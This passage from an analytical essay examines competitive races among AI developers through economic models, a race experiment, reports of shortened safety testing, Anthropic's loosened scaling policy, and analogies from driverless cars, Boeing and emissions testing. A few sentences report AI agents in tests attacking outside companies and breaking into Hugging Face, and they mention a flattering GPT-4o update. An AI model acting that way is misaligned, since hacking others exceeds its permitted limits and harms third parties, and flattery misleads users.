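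The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Delay then prevents so little harm that companies would spend more than 50% on research even without a prize for speed. This is a serious limitation because surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the model's figure should be higher than general estimates because it assumes AI development has already reached full speed. That is reasonable, but Gan's split between the two forces still doesn't hold if the risk at full speed is 5%.

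### One cautious company, or many rivals

Suppose one company cuts its research share to the 0.06% that the common rule would set. Gan calculates that the two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. The cautious company has removed most of the danger from its own work, but a catastrophe at either rival would still ruin it.

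Each rival is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But each also has only one serious competitor left, so a small lead is worth more, which is a reason to speed up. Gan finds that rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what companies earn anyway, and by speeding up if it is small.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about one company's influence. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Their assumption that the reward for being first is enormous may explain the difference from Gan's model, in which a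 large prize also makes rivals slow down. If so, the remaining disagreement is about how much they slow down.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, and the race becomes more dangerous. Above a critical number, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so each might as well try to win.

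More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the same critical number of companies. When there are fewer companies than that, extra resources can make AGI safer because each company can do more safety work, so a government that limited computing power could increase the risk.

Gan also finds that more companies make a race more dangerous, even though each new company brings its own computing power. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, extra rivals can make each one slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

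Armstrong and colleagues found that five teams were safer than two in some cases. Those cases cannot arise in Gan's model, where all the companies are equally capable and any of them can cause a catastrophe before the race ends.

### What rivals can see

Gan's most surprising result is that complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each company's research would also speed up all the others, so no company could advance its own work by a month without adding a month's worth of danger for the whole industry. Each would therefore weigh the danger against the gain as someone setting a common rule would.

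Publication would be less effective in practice than in the model. A company that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could also use whatever a company publishes. Because Gan counts only loss of control, the model leaves out how publication could help people misuse AI.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a more limited kind of sharing between states. The leader gives the laggard some of its technical discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes last without anyone to enforce it.

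Companies can also learn about each other's progress without sharing research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can change their speed at any time, whereas Gan's companies choose one research share for the whole race. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only when a company's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge.

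Suppose that racing raises a company's profits by 20% a year, that its rival's racing lowers them by 10% a year, and that safety knowledge advances at half the speed of a racing company. If both companies slow to the pace of safety, each gives up about 5 percentage points of yearly growth, which is half of the net 10. If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up 10 points, and the danger returns once the rival overtakes it. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's results then give three cases:

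- If the risk is below 5% a year, the companies race, because even mutual restraint costs more than it saves.
- Between 5% and 10%, they may race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 10%, mutual restraint can last but an unconditional race cannot, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

Here, unlike in Tan's model, the size of a shared disaster can deter a company from racing, because when the leader pauses, the most advanced capabilities stop growing until its rival catches up.

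Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Companies build and use models internally before releasing them, so a company could promise to hold back but race in private until its next release. Its rival would then respond too late to erase the lead. In the example above, with a discount rate of 15% a year and a disaster risk of 5.5%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that companies will not sustain restraint if they can hide their progress for more than about a year. If the risk is 8%, they would have to be able to hide it for more than about eight years. Secrecy therefore matters most when restraint is only slightly better for the companies than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

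Openness about capabilities could backfire in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams in that model choose a level of safety only once. When companies can adjust their speed, information also lets each react if the other breaks a promise, which makes breaking it less attractive.

### When safety research encourages risk

Better safety research should make any race less dangerous, but competitors may use some of the improvement to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept their research share at 50%. Instead, they raise that share to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, rather than 5%, has a larger effect, but racing companies still face a 54% chance of catastrophe, compared with 4% if they also followed a common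 rule on speed.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a safety advance can raise the total risk. In their model, two states race to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each can deploy it immediately or wait to understand it better. More powerful versions are more useful for winning but also more dangerous.

Suppose a modest version has a 2% risk of disaster and a powerful version has a 20% risk, which a state considers too high. If researchers reduce the powerful version's risk to 10%, the state may use it, and the actual risk rises from 2% to 10%. Further research lowers the risk, but the state is less safe than at the start until the risk falls to 2%.

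A state that hated its rival more might have deployed the powerful version even at a 20% risk, in which case the same research would have halved it. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that safety advances are more likely to reduce the danger when rivals are more hostile, although hostility itself never makes a race safer.

These reversals may be uncommon. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about a related model that all three researchers worked on, calls them an "edge case". It also says that safer technology can lead people to take more risk even without competition, though competition often strengthens this effect.

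Fudenberg and Koh conclude, more hopefully, that faster safety progress favours restraint. This is because safety research in their model raises the level of capability that is free of risk, so companies that stay within that level give up less growth. By contrast, safety research in Stafford and colleagues' model makes a risky product less risky without making it safe, which can be just enough to tempt a state to use it.

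### An experiment with 338 people

Stafford and colleagues also predict that the most dangerous competitor is often a hostile one that is behind but still close enough to win by cutting corners. A competitor that is far behind or less hostile tends to wait. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

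Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

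Unsafe development carried a risk of losing everything. A player who always chose it faced their group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%), and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer this loss, and their opponent lost nothing as a result.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose unsafe development would earn 68 each before any setback. Allowing for setbacks, the unsafe pair could expect 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. They could therefore expect slightly more than the safe pair in the lowest-risk group and much less in the other two.

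Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not make people choose unsafe development less often. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk later.

They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant's next move would be unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe move. People who started with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

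The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe move. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. When a player had just made an unsafe move and the opponent a safe one, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to make another unsafe move.

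The researchers found these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The patterns also don't establish what caused what. A player's choice depends on the whole game so far, so a pair might keep making unsafe moves for reasons other than copying each other.

### From players to companies

The experiment cannot show that competition made people take more risks, because every participant had a rival. Researchers could test this by comparing the pairs with people who played alone or who shared the prize equally regardless of speed. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game does not show how people behave when others bear part of the harm, one of the two forces in Gan's model.

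Participants could see their accumulated risk, while AI companies must guess theirs. Companies also have months to decide, employees who may object, and reputations that last longer than a nine-round game. These differences could make them more careful than strangers playing online, but companies also have investors and far more money at stake. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often companies cut corners. It is more useful for suggesting what to look for in their records, such as whether a company shortens its tests after a rival does or after losing the lead.

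The experiment's clearest pattern may also work differently among companies. Participants learned after each round whether their opponent had played safe, but companies see much less of how a rival tested its model. If a rival releases a model early because its tests were efficient, a company may wrongly conclude that the rival skipped tests, and respond by skipping some of its own.

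## Commercial competition and the time given to safety work

A company's records could show whether it cuts testing when a rival gets ahead, but developers keep most of these records private. The public evidence consists of press reports about testing times, the companies' written safety rules, statements by employees, and what Anthropic told investors before offering shares to the public. This evidence leaves little doubt that developers feel pressure to move fast, and Anthropic has said it loosened its rules partly because of competitors. There is much less evidence that competition has made anyone's tests worse.

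### From six months to a few days

Testers had six months to examine OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers now had days, sometimes less than a week, to examine a new model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one tester called this "reckless", and that some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), so its report of shorter testing is probably right. OpenAI answered that it still put safety first, and pointed to its automated tools and its tests of "near final" models.

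Automated testing can take days rather than months. If 1,000 copies of a model each complete one test per second, they finish 432 million tests in five days, but the results are informative only if the tests resemble real use.

Short deadlines harm slow tests more than fast ones. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a new version of its plan for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under this plan, every model that might cross a danger threshold goes through automated tests, and an internal safety group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by expert red teams. Laboratory studies can take weeks. The trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, lasted eight. Outside testers also need time to learn how to get the most out of an unfamiliar model, so in four days they might miss an ability that they would have found in ten. A company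 can start this work on an unfinished model, but the results apply to the final one only if little changes in between.

Newer releases may also need less testing than GPT-4 did. OpenAI says it can now improve its models more often and with less training, so each release may differ less from the last. If a company releases twelve small updates a year and tests each for a week, it does twelve weeks of testing a year, about half as much as GPT-4 received. But twelve small updates can add up to a major change that no tester has examined for longer than a week. The Financial Times report is therefore good evidence that testing became much shorter, but it can't show how much less the tests found.

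Companies have also published safety reports late. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Google DeepMind went weeks in 2025 without publishing a safety report for its flagship model, and the first report it published gave few details. Google may have finished its tests on time and only written them up late, but customers and outside researchers did not have the results in the meantime.

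### Rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI's plan of April 2025, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also contains a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". Before doing so, the company must rigorously confirm what its competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

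The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model protect few people if attackers can use another. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a competitor's stop 50%. Most attackers will choose the competitor's model, so lowering OpenAI's figure to 60% may add little danger. But if the competitor later raises its figure to 99%, OpenAI's model becomes the easier one to misuse, and the clause sets no deadline for OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards again.

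The last condition, which OpenAI says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", limits how far a race could go. If every developer had the same clause, none could lower its safeguards below those of the least careful developer. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a 2023 promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

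Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic blames a collective action problem, in which a group does badly because no member can fix things by acting alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

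An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The last row of the table follows from what the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
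| One competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes most sense in an assurance game, where each company prefers to be careful if the others are. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. If there were four such competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four would provide it is about 41%.

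Anthropic kept some of its protections. It says it will maintain or improve its existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The July 2026 version still had an appendix on competitors.

This is the strongest evidence that competition has narrowed a safety margin, because Anthropic itself gives other developers' behaviour as its reason. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* also reports that the company cited pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in unilateral promises. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

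However, the change concerns what Anthropic will do in future and does not show that it has skipped any test. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for careless competitors rather than responding to one. A company also has a reason to blame its competitors, since this sounds better than admitting it might fail to meet its own standard.

Voluntary promises can also weaken without competition. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. Obsolete reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025 before fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision of its policy had changed how the levels worked, and that the policy did state which capabilities would require the fourth level. Competition may have played no part, because a company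 can rewrite a rule whenever it becomes inconvenient if nobody outside can enforce it.

Obsolete also quotes an unnamed senior safety researcher at a leading developer, who predicted in February 2024 that voluntary rules would work until companies got close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure would override them. Anthropic's change two years later fits the prediction, though a single anonymous forecast is weak evidence.

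### What employees say

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework. In an essay explaining why he left, which thezvi quotes at length, Robinson wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and should work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

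Robinson put much of the blame on culture and on missing knowledge. He told the New York Times that "we don't know how" to make AI systems want the right things, and that the trouble was not a lack of resources or effort. This supports the argument about technical difficulty more than the one about competition, because a company with no competitors and plenty of time wouldn't know how either. Competition would still matter, since Robinson wants researchers to find the answer before companies build much more capable systems.

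Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". Another employee, who writes as roon, defended the company's practice of releasing models in steps and learning from their use. roon argued that if it is now too dangerous to go much further, people will have learned this thanks to those releases. Both employees were giving their own views, not an official response.

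In the same exchange, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that companies should learn from releases what they can't learn any other way, but that releasing a product with known flaws speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. The flattering GPT-4o update partly fits the second case, since expert testers had already said that something was off. *Obsolete* reports that, days before OpenAI withdrew the update, an employee boasted that the company had never shipped an update to that line of models so quickly.

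*How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times in September 2026, reports that OpenAI set its latest internal model to work on a famous unsolved mathematics problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had solved it. Murgia reports that this took about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. The episode illustrates how fast rivalry can redirect a company's resources, though these resources may not have come from safety work.

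The same article describes how AI companies failed to notice what their agents were doing during tests. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had accidentally left test systems connected to the internet, and Anthropic's agents attacked outside companies. People make such mistakes whether or not they are in a hurry.

The leaders of four large AI companies partly conceded the critics' point that September by agreeing that development needed to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also promised outside evaluators early access to their systems. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, described the leaders as well-meaning people trapped in a race to the bottom. President Trump hinted that they had other motives for calling for a slowdown.

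A former Anthropic researcher gave Murgia a different explanation for why companies keep going: "Hubris. Fear that the next guy will do it even worse." This resembles enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team takes risks because it dislikes the idea of a rival winning. If the researcher is right, companies could race even with no money at stake.

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so if only 1% thought the company was reckless, that would be 53 people, enough for one resignation a week for a year. Those who stay have a bias too, because many own shares that could lose value if the company slowed down. Testimony is most useful when it includes details that others can check, such as which test a manager shortened and what a competitor had just released.

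### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe its business and its risks in a prospectus. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft, in which the company said that new models drive its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. The company also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases an inherent part of staying at the frontier.

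According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. The company warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained competitors.

The 80% figure does not show that a delay of a few months would be ruinous. Many customers who move to a new model would have kept paying for the old one if the new one had come out later. A company that replaced all its models every five months would earn all its revenue from models less than six months old, even if it had no competitors.

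A better measure of the pressure would be how many customers leave when a company falls behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to models that compared badly with OpenAI's, but also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and possible seasonal effects. Customers therefore seem to notice which model is best. But Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months, and Yeni Şafak reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. A company that falls behind for one quarter apparently gets another chance, which it would not get in a winner-takes-all race.

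Fixed costs give Anthropic another reason to hurry. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, it must pay about $450 billion for computing power over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages between $3.8 billion and $5.4 billion a month, compared with revenue of about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. If Anthropic delays a model for another month of testing, it still has to pay for most of that computing power. It also cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July, so it has less money from each answer to spend on extra safety checks.

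Wang and Soni report that Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it was not short of cash. Computing power and skilled researchers may be scarcer than money.

In one sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research to safety work. The racing companies in Gan's model devote about 9%. One week at one company isn't enough to show whether competition has reduced the share.

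Companies list almost anything that could go wrong in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over undisclosed risks. A warning that safety measures "could" slow Anthropic down is therefore not an admission that it has weakened those measures. Anthropic also told investors that it expects the market to reward reliable and trustworthy AI, which would give it a commercial reason to be careful.

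### Separating competition from other causes

Developers might have shortened their testing even without competitors. Better tools let them finish sooner, and smaller updates give them less to check. AI systems also help build their successors, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A monopolist would face the same problem, although it could more easily delay a release.

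Allowing more time between safety evaluations can also improve them. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. It said the shorter interval encouraged rushed work, though an outsider might have suspected that commercial pressure was behind the change. Anthropic had completed its latest evaluations three days late and thought the extra days had improved them.

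To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare cases that differ in competitive pressure but are otherwise alike. Suppose a strong competitor starts selling coding models but not medical ones. Over the next year, a developer's testing time falls from 30 days to 15 for its coding models, and from 30 to 25 for its medical models. If better testing tools saved the same amount of time on both, they account for 5 of the 15 days cut from testing the coding models, and competition probably accounts for the other 10.

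The researchers would then have to count the serious faults that people discovered after release to find out whether the lost days mattered. If faults became more common only in the coding models, competition would have reduced the safety margin. Otherwise, the developer may have cut only time that it had been wasting.

This comparison is difficult for general-purpose models because the same model often serves both markets. Researchers could instead compare a company's releases that closely followed a competitor's with its other releases. They would need to account for how much each model had improved, and for companies that release a model early only because it is ready early.

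The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic does not come from such comparisons. The Financial Times compared OpenAI with its own past, but OpenAI's competitors, tools and models all changed between 2023 and 2025. A proper comparison would need every developer to disclose how long testers had with each model and which version they tested. If only one company disclosed this, it might look bad to customers, so a regulator would probably have to require it of every developer.

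## When competition makes products safer

A company that sells a dangerous product is more likely to lose customers when they can switch to a competitor. If buyers avoid careless AI developers, competition pushes developers to test more as well as to release earlier, and the pressure to release earlier won't necessarily be stronger.

In a market, carelessness can hurt a firm in several ways. A bank that keeps having to correct its chatbot's mistakes can switch to another company's model. A firm can lose its good reputation or its licence after one bad accident. Courts can also make the firm pay for the harm, which gives it a reason to protect people who never bought anything from it.

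A safety-minded leading company may make its rivals safer too. Once it shows that a precaution is affordable, customers can ask other companies for it, and a court can ask why a rival went without it. Anthropic's 2023 plan for severe risks may have had this effect, since twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, though governments were also asking for them. The effect seems weaker for expensive precautions. Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause because it would not commit to pausing while others carried on.

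### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

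Narayanan and Kapoor still see a need for regulation. They call races to the bottom on safety "extremely common" in history, and cite American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Companies in these industries could pass the costs of poor safety on to customers and workers, who found it hard to judge the danger. The races ended when regulators made the companies bear those costs, for example through inspections or liability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI races to differ between industries, and want each industry's regulators to deal with the race in that industry. In an interview quoted by O'Reilly, Narayanan said that safety did not require extraordinary steps such as pausing AI.

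They also make large exceptions. They leave out military AI and admit that a company could be so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation for the accident that caused it. Social media is their example of a market that failed. Competition from TikTok pushed other platforms to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Researchers still disagree about how much harm those algorithms do, so no company has clearly suffered for using them.

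This leaves less disagreement than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can reward carelessness when the harm falls on others. The dispute is about how many of AI's harms fall on others, and whether regulators will have time to respond. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their expectation that people will adopt advanced AI slowly. If customers adopt it quickly, they will skip many of the trials that are supposed to expose a bad system.

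Another difficulty is that accidents can happen before a product reaches customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could refuse to buy them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races to develop AI than about races to deploy it, but this accident happened during development.

### Waymo and Cruise

Their main evidence that safety pays is a comparison of four driverless car companies. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, expanded cautiously and now leads the market. Cruise and Tesla were more aggressive, and Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture.

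Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer that caused any injury, whoever was at fault. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) puts the difference at 45 serious crashes and 707 crashes with any injury. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 48 serious crashes over the same distance and that Waymo had about three. Chance can strongly affect a count that small, so it is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 82% to 99%, though even 82% would be impressive.

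The figures are Waymo's own, but the company reports its crashes to federal authorities. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and includes work with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The record is still too short to establish how often the cars kill people. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about 2.4 deaths over 220 million miles. A fleet just as deadly would have about a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death.

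Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did much worse than Waymo. In October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran her over, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars that month and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor think that losing the permits was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, and that safety also contributed to the failure of Uber's self-driving unit.

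Four companies is a small sample, and it is still unclear how much Tesla's approach will hurt it. Even if safety and success were unrelated, there would be a one-in-four chance that the safest company was also the most successful. Money from Waymo's wealthy parent could also explain both its patience and its engineering.

The Cruise example is stronger because the accident, the suspension and the collapse followed one another so closely. But a regulator was the first to seriously hurt the company. Passengers can notice a jerky ride, but they can't tell whether a car has a serious crash every 5 million miles or every 70 million. Competition rewarded Waymo's caution partly because California could take a careless rival off the road.

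### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, even though competition should make aircraft safer too. Everyone hears about a crash, investigators usually find the cause, and the manufacturer has money to pay the victims' families.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports on an 18-month investigation. Its first theme is production pressure. Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's new A320neo aircraft, so it tried to cut costs and keep to its schedule.

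The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

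The committee found several decisions that saved time or money at the expense of safety:

- In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 working hours from tests of the aircraft's electronics.
- In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's request for a second, computed measure of airspeed. They were concerned about the cost, and about a possible requirement to train pilots in simulators.
- The same year, employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and training.
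- In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Within hours it asked for, and got, permission to remove the software from the pilots' manual. The federal officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Training mattered because airlines save money when their pilots can move to a new aircraft without simulator training. Airlines could compare that cost between Boeing and Airbus, but not the risk from a faulty sensor, because Boeing withheld crucial information from its customers. Competition therefore gave Boeing a reason to improve the qualities airlines could judge and spend less on the rest.

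The committee's Democratic staff wrote the account, which documents the pressure but doesn't measure how much difference it made. Boeing's engineers also made bad assumptions, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do some of its checking. A monopolist might have cut the same tests to save money. The punishment did come when regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and 18 months later they still had not cleared it to fly. But it came too late to protect the passengers, who had no way to judge the aircraft themselves.

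Research on airlines suggests that competition can also affect safety through profits. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. If price wars leave an airline short of money, it may spend less on maintenance and experienced staff. However, accident rates kept falling after Congress let airlines compete freely on fares in 1978. Aircraft were improving and the government had kept its safety rules, so the industry as a whole could become safer even if the least profitable airlines were more dangerous than the rest.

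### When customers want a careless seller

Some customers prefer the less careful company. Car owners, for example, generally want their cars to pass an emissions test, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which testing company the owners choose.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price, so stations could not compete by charging less. Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this increase means that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

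Busy areas might simply have cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars. These stations had no customers to lose, and they were not more lenient when they had more neighbours. The effect appeared only in cars from before the 2001 model year, whose results mechanics could manipulate more easily. Newly opened stations, which badly needed customers, responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. It is hard to explain all of these results unless stations were passing cars improperly to win customers.

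Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies can test cars in each area. They compared results from 15 million inspections of older vehicles before and after a new competitor arrived. The share of cars that passed the emissions test at existing test stations rose from about 90% to 95%, so these stations rejected half as many polluting cars. Pollution measured by nearby air monitors rose by about 20%.

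The effect was strongest when a monopoly got its first competitor. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most stations already had nearby rivals, so one more made little difference. If the same is true of AI, comparing a market of four developers with one of five would show little about the overall effect of competition.

Stations in Chile also passed more cars on mechanical safety after a competitor arrived, but Barahona and colleagues found no effect on road accidents. They suggest that drivers learn about a fault during the inspection even if the car passes, then repair it or drive more carefully. This is plausible because bad brakes endanger the driver, while a dirty exhaust mostly harms other people. Accidents also have many other causes, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

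Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating. Volkswagen had installed devices that detected when a car was in a laboratory test and changed how it ran. Buyers got the car they wanted, but the test results misled regulators about its emissions on the road.

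### Four conditions

These cases suggest that competition improves safety when buyers can observe how safe a product is, when they suffer the harm themselves, when the harm comes soon and people can trace it to the company, and when the company can pay for the damage. Boeing's customers could not observe the danger. Chilean drivers could more or less observe how much their cars polluted, but their neighbours breathed the exhaust. Social media companies escape pressure to be safer because the harm is hard to trace to them.

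A calculation shows how quickly partial failures add up. Suppose a precaution costs a company $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But the company compares the $3 million with what it expects to pay itself, which is

cut in the chance of an accident × chance that victims win in court × discount for delay × amount the company can pay.

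If victims win half the time and the company pays five years later, then at a discount rate of 10% a year the benefit falls to 1% × 0.5 × 0.62 × $1 billion, or $3.1 million. That is barely enough for the company to buy the precaution. If the company could pay only $500 million before going bankrupt, the benefit would be $1.55 million and it would not buy the precaution. Avoiding the loss of customers would add to the benefit, but only if customers would learn of the accident and care about it.

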